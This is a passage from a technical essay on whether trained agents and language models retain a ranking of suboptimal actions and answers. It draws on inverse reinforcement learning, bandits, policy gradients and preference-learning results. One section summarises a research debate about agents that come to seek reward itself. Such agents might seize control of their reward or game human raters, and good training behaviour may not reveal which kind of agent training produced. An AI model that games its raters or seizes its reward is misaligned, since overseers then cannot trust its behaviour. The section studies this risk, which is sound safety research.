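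These results require evidence of an optimal policy for each new environment, with the reward kept the same. A policy trained in one maze may not be optimal in the next, so we can't use the theorem to predict what it would do there.

### Agents that randomize

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that earn a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is a number $\lambda$ times the entropy, or randomness, of the agent's choice. An agent that maximizes reward plus this bonus has some chance of taking every action and a higher chance of taking better ones. For example, if $\lambda$ is 2, an action with a total value of 6 is $e^{(6-2)/2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as one with a total value of 2.

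The probability of a worse action shows how much worse that action is. Cao and colleagues proved that once we know such a policy, the environment and $\lambda$, the reward depends on only one unknown number per state. In the earlier example with ten states and four actions, that leaves ten adjustable numbers, compared with 40 for rewards that share an ordinary optimal policy.

The ten numbers work like the potentials in potential shaping, so by the equivalence theorem described earlier, they don't affect how the reward ranks policies in that environment. An agent that randomizes this way therefore reveals the complete ordering of policies through its behavior in a single environment.

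The remaining uncertainty matters when the environment changes. Earlier, we gave the state L a potential of 2, so moving left first earned 2 and the next move lost 2. Suppose the task in a new environment ends after the first move. The agent has no reason to prefer either direction under the original reward, because all of that reward came at the end of the third move. Under the shaped reward, it prefers left because it gains 2 and the task ends before it can lose them.

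Watching the agent in both environments would distinguish these two rewards. More generally, Cao and colleagues show that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they are different enough. The difference can also be in the discount factor. With ten states and four actions, the test for "different enough" is a system of 40 equations in 20 unknowns, and the environments usually pass if the actions' effects vary enough.

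Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe changes to the reward that don't affect the policy in a given environment, so no number of demonstrations there can reveal them. Their method first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. The method assumes that the expert randomizes as Cao and colleagues' agents do, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

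Full recovery of the reward isn't always necessary. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a weaker condition that is enough to train good policies in new environments.

### Actions that are never worth taking

If the reward depends only on the state, Amin and Singh's theorem implies that we could recover the whole ordering of policies by watching a strictly optimal agent in every possible environment. The case where the reward can also depend on the action and the next state is harder. It is still an open problem to find a simple condition for two such rewards to have the same optimal policies under every transition function, meaning every possible assignment of probabilities to next states.

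One conjecture was that this happens only when the two rewards also rank all policies the same way under every transition function. The exception was rewards whose optimal policies don't depend on the transition function. For example, if one action always earns 0 and all the others lose something, that action is optimal wherever the actions lead, whatever the order of the other actions' losses.

A counterexample from 2026 shows that the exception is too narrow, because two rewards can agree about every action that is ever optimal but disagree about two actions that never are. For example, an environment might have two states, one rich and one poor, and a discount factor of 0.5. Two ordinary actions each earn 1 in the rich state and 0 in the poor one. In either state, a third action earns −10 and a fourth earns −20.

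After any action, future rewards are worth at most 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. So the third action can return at most −9, even if it leads straight to the rich state. An agent that takes only ordinary actions never gets less than 0. The third and fourth actions are therefore never optimal, whatever the transition function. Swapping their penalties leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

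But the ordering of policies changes. Always taking the third action returns −20 under the first reward and −40 under the second, while always taking the fourth returns −40 under the first and −20 under the second. The exception doesn't apply, because the choice between the two ordinary actions depends on which is more likely to lead to the rich state. The conjecture might hold if it were restricted to policies that can be optimal under some transition function.

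Changing the transition function changes where actions lead, but here it never removes any of the ordinary actions from the agent's options. To learn whether the agent prefers the third action or the fourth, we would have to offer it only those two. Amin and Singh avoid this problem because rewards in their setting depend only on states, so the experimenter can limit the agent to any two states by making every action lead to one or the other.

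### Knowledge of the environment

Another group of results concerns what a successful policy reveals about its *environment*. They are easy to mistake for results about the reward, partly because the mathematics is similar.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who knows the reward and that the environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, but nothing else about it. The observer initially regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. The paper proves that learning the optimal policy gives this observer exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment.

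The proof uses a count like the one that gave 315. There are $m^n$ deterministic policies, and almost every environment has exactly one that is optimal. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Learning the optimal policy therefore divides the possibilities by $m^n$.

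With seven states and two actions, the formula gives 7 bits. Learning that "always left" is optimal in every state also reveals 7 bits about the ordering, because the 128 policies divide the 40,320 orderings into groups of 315. But in the three-choice example we knew the environment and wanted to learn about the reward, whereas Harwood and colleagues take the reward as given. They get the same answer for any non-constant reward that depends only on the state.

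The policy reveals little even about the environment. With ten states and four actions, it provides 20 bits of information, while a full description of the environment requires 360 separate probabilities. The result also applies only to policies that are exactly optimal, deterministic and without memory.

An agent that can pursue many goals reveals much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps of this kind in it. Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then estimate each transition probability $P$ from the policy alone, with an error of at most

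$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an optimal agent ($\delta = 0$) and a transition probability of one half, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201.

The observer poses more choices by giving the agent many goals, each of which it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's first action for each goal indicates which way is more likely to succeed, and together these actions determine the probabilities. By contrast, an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action reveals nothing definite about them.

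In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model was accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to agents that can't see the whole state, and proves that it also holds for less general agents.

Richens and colleagues point out that recovering an environment from an agent's behavior parallels recovering its reward. We need the agent's optimal policy in several environments to determine the reward fully, and its optimal policy for several goals to determine the environment fully. They also contrast their approach with Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives both beliefs and a utility function from an agent's preferences. Savage's theorem requires a preference order over all the actions, while a policy specifies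 only the most preferred ones.

Both results concern knowledge of the environment, not the reward. Harwood and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the reward, and Richens and colleagues give the agent its goals. If an agent that can predict where every action leads also had the reward function, it could work out that RRR returns more than LLR, but neither result shows that it has one.

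## Whether finding the best action requires ranking the others

A learner can't discover that one action is best without comparing it with others. During training, it collects rewards from actions it will later abandon, and its parameters change in response. So even if an optimal policy doesn't need to rank the suboptimal actions, training might produce that ranking as a by-product and leave it in the agent.

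This is a serious objection, and for some training methods it is largely right.

### The cost of the search

The simplest setting is a multi-armed bandit, which has one state and several actions, each giving a noisy reward. Suppose the mean rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.49, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The number of samples needed to tell two actions apart is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between their mean rewards. After 34 samples of each action, the average for the 0.9 action is higher than the average for the 0.5 action 95% of the time. The learner needs about 54,000 samples of each, 1,600 times as many, to put the 0.5 and 0.49 actions in the right order equally reliably. If it stops at 34, its averages for those two actions are in the right order only about 52% of the time.

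Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, settled how the cost of finding the best action depends on the gaps. If $\Delta_i$ is the gap between action $i$ and the best action, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error, the expected number of samples is, up to constant factors,

$$H\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + \mathrm{Ent}\right), \qquad H = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

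The sum covers every action except the best one. Ent, the "gap entropy", measures how widely the required samples are spread over gaps of different sizes. It is zero here because 0.4 and 0.41 fall in the same factor-of-two band. An algorithm that doesn't know the gaps in advance may also need extra samples, and how many depends on the smallest gap.

This formula uses only the gaps to the best action. In the example, raising the third action's mean from 0.49 to 0.5 changes $H$ only from about 12.2 to 12.5, so the best action is about as easy to find as before. But the other two actions now tie, and no number of samples could rank one above the other. The formula leaves out constant factors. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier, 2016) shows that for very small $\delta$, the exact number of samples needed depends on a more complicated "characteristic time".

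To sort all the actions, a learner has to separate each one from its neighbor in the ranking. According to *MaxGap Bandit* (2019), the number of samples needed to find an action's next-higher neighbor is at least one over the squared gap between the two, which is 10,000 for the 0.49 action. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking from Noisy Comparisons*, found the same dependence for a learner that sees only which of two items won a noisy comparison. In that setting, the gap is how far the better item's chance of winning is above one half.

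An efficient search for the best action still produces a rough ranking of the others. It takes an action with gap $\Delta$ about $1/\Delta^2$ times, which is enough to estimate the action's mean to within a modest fraction of $\Delta$. The estimates will therefore usually rank actions with gaps of 0.1 and 0.8 correctly, but they will often misorder actions with gaps of 0.4 and 0.41.

Without noise, even a simple search can reveal the return of every trajectory. In the three-choice example, an agent that tries each of the eight trajectories once sees all eight returns. Whether it still has them after training depends on what the training method stores.

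### What a value learner stores and what it does

Q-learning stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

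Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $s'$ is the next state. If the agent keeps trying every move in the three-choice example, the estimates converge to the 14 numbers in the first section's table of best returns still reachable. The rows for the last move list the returns of all eight trajectories, so the table contains the whole reward ordering.

The same is true more generally. With exact values and a known environment, we can recover the average reward for each action by subtracting the discounted value of what comes next:

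$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(S',a')\right]$$

But the agent's behavior depends on very little of this information. The greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, reduces the 14 numbers to seven moves. The moves stay the same if we swap the returns of LRL and RRL, although the stored numbers change.

The agent has the ranking if we count its table of values as part of the agent, but not if we mean only its policy. This matters in practice because an engineer can change which actions are available. If the engineer blocks the best action in a state and the greedy rule picks the action with the next-highest estimate, the stored ranking of that state's actions becomes visible in the agent's behavior.

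The ranking is only as good as the estimates, which depend on exploration. Suppose the agent makes a random move 10% of the time and otherwise follows "always left". It then goes right on 5% of moves, reaches the state RR once in 400 attempts at the task, and produces RRR once in 8,000. These visits are eventually enough if there is no noise, but with noise the estimates for RRR and RRL can stay poor long after the agent has become very good at the task.

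The policy can also be optimal when the estimates for the other actions are wrong. Lin and Zhou (2019), in *Ranking Policy Gradient*, observed that on complicated tasks, learned values may rank actions correctly but are hardly accurate as numbers. They trained a system on relative scores instead. For the scores to be optimal, they require only that the highest-scoring action also has the highest true value.

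Recent work on robot control distinguishes the information needed to determine values from the information needed to choose actions. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, studied agents in which one part chooses intermediate goals and passes them in compressed form to another part, which acts. In their simplest example, an agent on a line can step left or right towards a goal. The value of its position depends only on the distance to the goal, so a code that records only the distance preserves the value exactly but omits the direction in which the agent should step.

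The same problem appeared in simulated tasks with cubes. Even with perfect intermediate goals, policies succeeded much less often when they used codes learned for predicting values than when they used codes learned for choosing actions. The value estimates were good, and nearly always rose as the agent got closer to the goal.

In the line example, an agent that knows only which side the goal is on can always step toward it, but can't tell how far it has to go. So an agent can act well without knowing the values, even when the values are simple.

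### What exact gradients leave in the tail

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without needing a table of values. A standard choice is the softmax policy, which gives each action $a$ a parameter $\theta_a$ and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$. Every action's probability stays above zero, so the probabilities of suboptimal actions could reflect how good those actions are.

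Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyzed this method when the learner knows the mean rewards exactly. With one state, training changes each parameter at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_a}{dt} = \pi_a\,(r_a - \bar r),$$

where $\pi_a$ is the action's probability, $r_a$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's current average reward. Actions that beat the average gain, and the others lose. Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall from the best reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ and no faster.

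We can use the same equation to derive how the remaining probability is divided among the suboptimal actions. This derivation is our own, not a published theorem, and it assumes a single best action, written $*$, and very small steps.

1. Let $\Delta_a$ be action $a$'s gap to the best action, and let $R = \sum_b \pi_b \Delta_b$ be the policy's current shortfall. The best action pulls ahead of $a$ at the rate
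$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_*}{\pi_a} = \pi_a\Delta_a + (\pi_* - \pi_a)R.$$
2. Late in training, $\pi_*$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are small. Write $y_a = \pi_a\Delta_a$ for the part of the shortfall that action $a$ causes. Then, approximately,
$$\frac{dy_a}{dt} = -y_a\,(y_a + R).$$
3. For two losers $a$ and $b$, this gives
$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{y_a}{y_b} = -(y_a - y_b).$$
Whichever of the two causes more of the shortfall shrinks faster, so over time they even out.
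4. Once they are even, each of the $K-1$ losers causes the same share of $R$. The equation in step 2 becomes $dy/dt = -Ky^2$, so $y = 1/(Kt)$ and
$$\pi_a \approx \frac{1}{K\,\Delta_a\,t}.$$

Each loser therefore ends with a probability inversely proportional to its gap. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the losers' gaps are 0.5 and 1, so their probabilities end in a ratio of 2 to 1. When we solve the equations numerically from equal starting probabilities, the losers are at about 5% and 2.6% by the time the best action reaches 92%, already close to that ratio.

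Published results agree with this where they overlap. Removing the noise from an equation in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) gives the equation in step 1. Adding up the losing actions' shares gives a total shortfall of $(K-1)/(Kt)$, which has the $1/t$ form that Mei and colleagues proved. For three actions and the step size they used, the shortfall is about 1.7 divided by the number of steps, well below their upper bound of 45 divided by the number of steps.

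The objection is therefore correct in this setting. Even when a policy takes the best action almost all the time, the small probabilities it gives the other actions reveal how those actions rank and the ratios between the gaps in their rewards.

But the ranking can take a very long time to appear if the policy initially favors a worse suboptimal action over a better one. Near the end of the process in step 3, the remaining imbalance shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/K}$. With three actions, training a thousand times longer reduces it by a factor of ten. With ten actions, the same extra training only halves it, so the probabilities of the suboptimal actions may depend more on where the policy started than on the reward.

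Natural policy gradient is a variant that rescales the update, and it leaves a much clearer ranking. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, give a form of it that, with one parameter per action, simply adds the step size $\eta$ times the reward to each parameter at each step. After $t$ steps,

$$\pi_t(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta t r_a}.$$

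With equal starting probabilities, rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and $\eta t = 10$, the best action has a probability of 99.3% and the middle one is 148 times as likely as the worst. An agent that earns an entropy bonus with $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$ has exactly this policy, and such an agent's behavior reveals its complete ordering of policies.

Suboptimal actions are harder to rank when their rewards are close. Take the rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.49 again, and suppose the 0.49 action starts out twice as likely as the 0.5 action. Natural policy gradient corrects this order once $\eta t$ passes about 69, but by then the 0.9 action has gained on the 0.5 action by a factor of about a trillion. The two lower actions are now in the right order, but they are so unlikely that samples from the policy would almost never show it.

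In tasks with several states, the update in each state is also proportional to how often the policy visits that state, according to Mei and colleagues' 2020 paper. In the three-choice example, the probability of starting with a right turn eventually falls roughly as $1/(2t)$, so the total amount of training in the state R grows only as half the logarithm of $t$. Training a thousand times longer adds about three and a half units of training there, and even less in RR, which the agent reaches only by going right twice. The result that this method eventually finds an optimal policy assumes that training sometimes starts in every state.

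### Shared features can reverse the losers

So far, each action has had its own parameter. A neural network shares parameters between actions, so an update to one also changes the others. The 2025 paper by Mei and colleagues studies a simple version of this, in which each action's score is a weighted sum of a few features. One of its examples has four actions, two features and rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6:

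| Reward | First feature | Second feature | Change in score per unit of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | −2 | +4 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 7 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

Natural policy gradient finds the weights that best fit the rewards, here 1 and −2, and repeatedly adds multiples of them to the policy's parameters. The last column follows from those weights. The action with reward 9 gains probability fastest and ends with nearly all of it, so training finds the best action. But the other actions end up in the reverse of their true order, with the worst action second and the second-best action last.

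This is a clear counterexample to the objection, because the learner uses all four rewards and finds the best action but gets every comparison between the other actions wrong. We would expect this from the paper's theorem, since natural policy gradient succeeds with such features if and only if the fitted rewards put the best action first, regardless of how they order the others.

Ordinary softmax policy gradient, however, got stuck on the action with reward 8 in the paper's experiment on the same problem. The paper proves that this method always reaches the best action if some choice of weights ranks all the actions correctly and the features meet one further condition. No choice of weights gives the correct ranking here. Intuitively, a learner that starts on the worst action can climb from 6 to 7 to 8 to 9 if each action is next to the one with the next higher reward, but it can get trapped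 if a good action is surrounded by worse ones.

The order of the suboptimal actions can therefore affect the search for the best one. This gives the objection some support, since the best action is easier to find when the features can represent the full ranking. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition on what the features can represent, and doesn't imply that the trained policy ends up with that ranking.

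### Actions the learner stops trying

Real learners don't know the mean rewards. They try an action, see what it pays and adjust. *Small steps no more* (2025) analyzes the basic version of this for a softmax policy with one state. If the learner takes action $b$ and receives a reward $r$, it changes the parameters by

$$\theta_b \leftarrow \theta_b + \eta\,(1-\pi_b)\,r, \qquad \theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \eta\,\pi_a\,r \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

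The change in the parameter of an action that the learner didn't take depends on that action's probability and on the reward $b$ earned, not on how good the untaken action is. If the learner has stopped taking an inferior action, that action's parameter may still change, but the change provides no new information about the action's reward.

The paper proves that this method converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size, provided no two actions have the same mean reward. The proof requires the learner to keep trying at least two actions forever, but the others can drop out. The parameter of an action that drops out stays finite, and its final value depends partly on chance in the few samples the learner drew.

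Successful learning also limits how much evidence the learner gathers about the worse actions. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits in Diffusion Environment*, studied a continuous-time model of the same method. With a small enough constant learning rate, the total reward the learner loses by not always taking the best action grows only as the logarithm of time. Since the learner loses reward whenever it takes a worse action, the total time it spends on them can grow only about as fast.

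The formula for the losers' probabilities gives rough estimates for the actions that pay 0.9, 0.5 and 0.49. With a step size of 0.1, the learner would take the 0.5 action between 100 and 200 times in the first million steps. Training a thousand times longer would add about 60. The learner would need about 54,000 samples of each losing action to rank the two reliably.

Noise can even make a learner favor the slightly worse of two nearly equal top actions for a very long time. Lattimore constructs a case with two such actions and a number of much worse ones. As the bad actions lose probability, the two good ones gain it unevenly, and unless the learning rate is very small, chance effectively determines which one comes to dominate. Jia and Ouyang's model converges to the best action at any constant learning rate, but this can take far longer than training lasts. Since chance can decide between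 two actions that the learner takes all the time, we shouldn't expect it to rank rarely taken actions reliably.

Natural policy gradient left the clearest ranking when the rewards were known, but it does worse when they are sampled. *Small steps no more* explains that, with sampled rewards and a constant learning rate, the method can commit to one action too early and then sample it forever. That action is sometimes not the best one, and then even the top of the ranking is wrong.

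### Keeping only the best attempt

Some methods deliberately discard the scores of worse options. Lin and Zhou's method collects trajectories while exploring and trains the policy to imitate the near-optimal ones. They prove that this is equivalent to maximizing a lower bound on the return. If only LLL counts as near-optimal in the three-choice example, the method treats RRL, which earns 6, the same as LRR, which earns 1, and trains the policy to imitate neither.

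A related approach draws several attempts and trains on the best of them. Within one batch, this doesn't compare the other attempts with each other. But over many batches, the choices can reflect some of the ranking below the top, because a lower-ranked answer can win a batch that doesn't include the best one. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C equally often, and A is better than B, which is better than C. If we draw two answers at a time and keep the better one, we keep A five times in nine, B three times and C once. A model that imitates these choices exactly will give B more often than C.

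This evidence nearly disappears with larger batches. If we draw 16 answers at a time, A is missing from only about one batch in 660. C wins only if all 16 answers are C, which happens about once in 43 million batches. The training data then consists almost entirely of A and contains very little information about how B compares with C.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

Often the reward itself doesn't distinguish among the actions that aren't best. A program might earn 1 if it passes its tests and 0 otherwise. If we change the three-choice example so that LLL earns 1 and the other seven outcomes earn 0, the reward ordering is still complete, but it has only two levels. An agent whose preferences matched this ordering perfectly would be indifferent among those seven.

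Any definite ranking of the failures in the trained policy must then come from somewhere else. Natural policy gradient with one parameter per action multiplies the probability of every failure by the same factor, so a failure that starts out ten times as likely as another stays ten times as likely. Ordinary policy gradient slowly evens out these probabilities, at the $t^{-1/K}$ rate found earlier. In both cases, any difference between two failures at the end of training is left over from the starting policy. This matters when the starting policy is a language model, which already strongly favors some answers over others.

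The tie is between complete trajectories, but a reward of this kind can still distinguish between earlier moves. If the agent moves at random after its first choice, going left first leads to a pass a quarter of the time, while going right first never does. In a longer task, two poor first moves might leave the agent with different chances of recovering, and it can learn that difference during training while it still makes both moves.

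### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

An agent that wanted reward for its own sake and knew how the reward function worked could rank options it had never tried by calculating what each would earn. It could do this regardless of how, or whether, training had taught it to rank the options below the best one.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we shouldn't expect training to produce such an agent by default. In his account, which mainly addresses policy gradient methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for putting away trash gets better at noticing trash and picking it up, but it doesn't necessarily care about the reward. Turner also concludes that reward "does not express relative goodness", which would mean that the reward ordering is the wrong place to look for the agent's preferences.

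In his essay's pass-or-fail example, an agent gets a reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then equally favors reaching the goal, reaching red objects and getting reward, because the three always occur together in training.

Turner acknowledges that some algorithms are proven to find the optimal policy. If a person learned by such an algorithm, and taking a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, the person would eventually travel there to take it. But the proofs assume that the learner tries every action, and a real-world agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner therefore argues that the proofs don't apply to real-world agents.

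Commenters disagreed about how strong this argument is. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that if an agent has a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy of doing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than a policy of trying to complete the task, so he would usually expect training to select the first policy. He thought incomplete exploration could plausibly lead an agent to value the task instead only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

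Steve Byrnes thought that a strong correlation between reward and the task early in training might be enough. By the time the agent could encounter cases where they diverge, it might already care about the task and understand that experiencing the other kind of reward would change what it wants. It might then avoid those cases, much as a person avoids an addictive drug. Lukas Finnveden suggested that this is plausible if reward and the task match almost perfectly except when the agent seizes control of the reward. He found it less plausible if there are always small differences, as when human raters score the agent and it can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what they will reward.

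Finnveden's distinction seems right, and it leaves the question open for any particular system. Turner noted that he hadn't yet analyzed what happens when training starts from a language model. More recently, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as a plausible outcome of training. It also describes agents that care only about the reward from their current action, not from the whole task, but behave like reward-seekers in typical cases. We can't tell from good behavior on the training tasks which kind of agent we have, although the two kinds may rank unfamiliar options quite differently.

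## Whether language models rank the answers they rarely give

The core argument concerns a policy that takes only the best actions, but a language model gives every possible answer some chance of appearing, even a terrible one. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. Such a policy isn't strictly optimal unless all answers earn the same reward, so the argument doesn't guarantee that the policy would stay the same if two bad answers exchanged rewards.

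In the terms used above, each answer is a trajectory, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text written so far.

A Boltzmann-rational policy makes worse choices less often, much like the agents that earn a bonus for randomness. It gives each action $a$ in state $s$ a probability that falls with the action's gap $\Delta(s,a)$ to the best one:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{-\Delta(s,a)/\lambda}$$

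The number $\lambda$ sets how random the agent is. If we know $\lambda$, we can find an action's gap by comparing its probability with that of the most likely action in the same state. If we also know the environment, the agent's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, by Theorem 3.3 of Skalse and colleagues, and therefore determines the complete ordering of policies.

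In the three-choice example, the optimal policy was "always left" both before and after LRL and RRL exchanged returns, but a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\lambda = 1$ changes its behavior. In the state L, it goes right 4.7% of the time under the original returns and 11.9% of the time after the exchange, because the gap between going left and going right falls from 3 to 2. Under the original returns, the probabilities of the eight trajectories range from 69% for LLL to 0.06% for LRR, in the same order as their returns. An observer could learn all this from trajectories alone, because the agent sometimes visits the four states that "always left" never reaches.

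So a model's small probabilities can contain a ranking of the answers it rarely gives. Whether they do depends on how developers train it.

### A reward mixed with a starting point

Developers usually begin with a model that already writes fluently, called the reference model. They then train it to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, restate the standard formula for the best possible policy under this objective:

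$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Natural policy gradient left a ranking of the same form among the losing actions, with the starting policy in place of the reference model.

The reward often comes from people who compare two answers. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater prefers A to B are $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$. If raters prefer A by 4 to 1, its reward is higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, use this to write the formula in terms of the share of raters $\alpha$ who prefer A:

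$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose raters prefer A to B by 4 to 1, but the reference model gives B 1,000 times A's probability. If $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 4, so the ideal trained model still favors B by 250 to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, and the model favors A by about 1,049 to 1. The order switches when $\beta$ is about 0.2.

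Both cases used the same reward, and training worked perfectly in both. A model can therefore respond to the reward exactly as intended and still be far more likely to give the worse answer.

If raters split evenly, the last factor is 1 and the model keeps the reference model's odds. If they all prefer A, the factor is infinite and the ideal model never gives B. Disagreement among raters is useful because it shows how far apart two answers are. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with this kind of noise reveal the distances between returns, which error-free comparisons don't. But Chen and colleagues report that most preference datasets use a single rater or publish only the majority's choice, which makes a 4-to-1 preference look the same as a unanimous one.

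### What it means for a model to rank two answers

In the example with $\beta = 1$, does the trained model rank A above B? The answer depends on where we look.

The model's *raw probability* ranks B first, since B is still 250 times as likely as A. Its *relative probability* is an answer's probability divided by the reference model's probability for the same answer, and this ranks A first by 4 to 1. We could also get a *stated comparison* by describing both answers to the model and asking which is better.

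In an ideal model, the relative probability recovers the reward almost completely. Rearranging the formula gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it drops out when we compare them. Someone who has both models can therefore rank all the answers to that prompt by reward, even those the trained model would almost never write. The trained model alone isn't enough, because its probabilities depend on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities.

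We can infer much less from the formula about how a model compares answers when asked. "Which of these two answers is better?" is a different prompt, and the reply to it has its own reward and reference probability. A model could reply correctly and still assign the worse answer the higher probability.

Chen and colleagues consider raw probability more important in practice, because it determines what users see. Relative probability is more useful for finding out what training added. Stated comparisons come closest to Thornley's behavioral preferences, since they record which of two options the model picks.

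### How well raw probabilities matched raters in 2024

Chen and colleagues tested the raw probabilities of open models with about 7 billion parameters, which are now old and small. Their measure was ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the other. For four trained models, they also used the formula to calculate the accuracy that ideal training would have reached. This required a dataset with several raters' votes on each pair. They didn't know every model's $\beta$, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the median result:

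| Model | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Ideal median | Accuracy, unadjusted | Ideal median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. The unadjusted figures are lower partly because raters usually prefer the longer answer, while an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so tends to be lower for longer answers. The adjustment uses the average probability per token instead. But models don't choose answers by that average, so it is unclear what the adjusted ranking means for their behavior.

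The reference model alone can't explain these results, because the ideal figures already allow for it. To see what goes wrong, Chen and colleagues trained models of their own with direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method behind the first two models in the table. DPO skips the separate step of learning a reward and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers. For a pair where raters prefer A to B, it reduces the loss

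$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The bracket measures how much A's probability has risen relative to B's since training began. It starts at zero, so the loss starts at $\ln 2$, or 0.69. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair must fall to 0.41 before A becomes more likely than B. Until then, training raises A's probability relative to B's, but B remains the more likely answer.

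That is mostly what happened. In one run with a model called Pythia 2.8B, the model had corrected less than 10% of the training pairs it initially ranked wrongly by the time its loss on new pairs was lowest, which is where a developer would normally stop training. It had mostly increased its margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

Some pairs are almost impossible to correct. In one, a user says they will check a review site before choosing a VPN service, and raters preferred a long paragraph of further advice to the reply "You're welcome." The reference model gave the short reply about $10^{199}$ times the probability of the long one. If raters preferred the long reply by 4 to 1, even an ideal model would favor it only if $\beta$ were below about 0.003.

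A model can get better at ranking answers without getting better at writing them. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the share of the model's answers that a GPT-4-based judge rated above the reference model's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while that share fell.

These results only partly test the lower end of the ranking. Each pair matches an answer that raters preferred with one they rejected. Some of the preferred answers may be poor too, but Chen and colleagues don't separate those pairs from the rest. They also used a dataset with four answers to each prompt and checked whether models put all four in the right order. The four trained models did so for 1.2% to 3.5% of prompts, with or without the length adjustment, while random guessing would succeed 4.2% of the time. This test includes the order of the three lower answers, but one misplaced answer anywhere counts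 as a failure, so we can't tell how often the models misordered those three.

### What relative probabilities add

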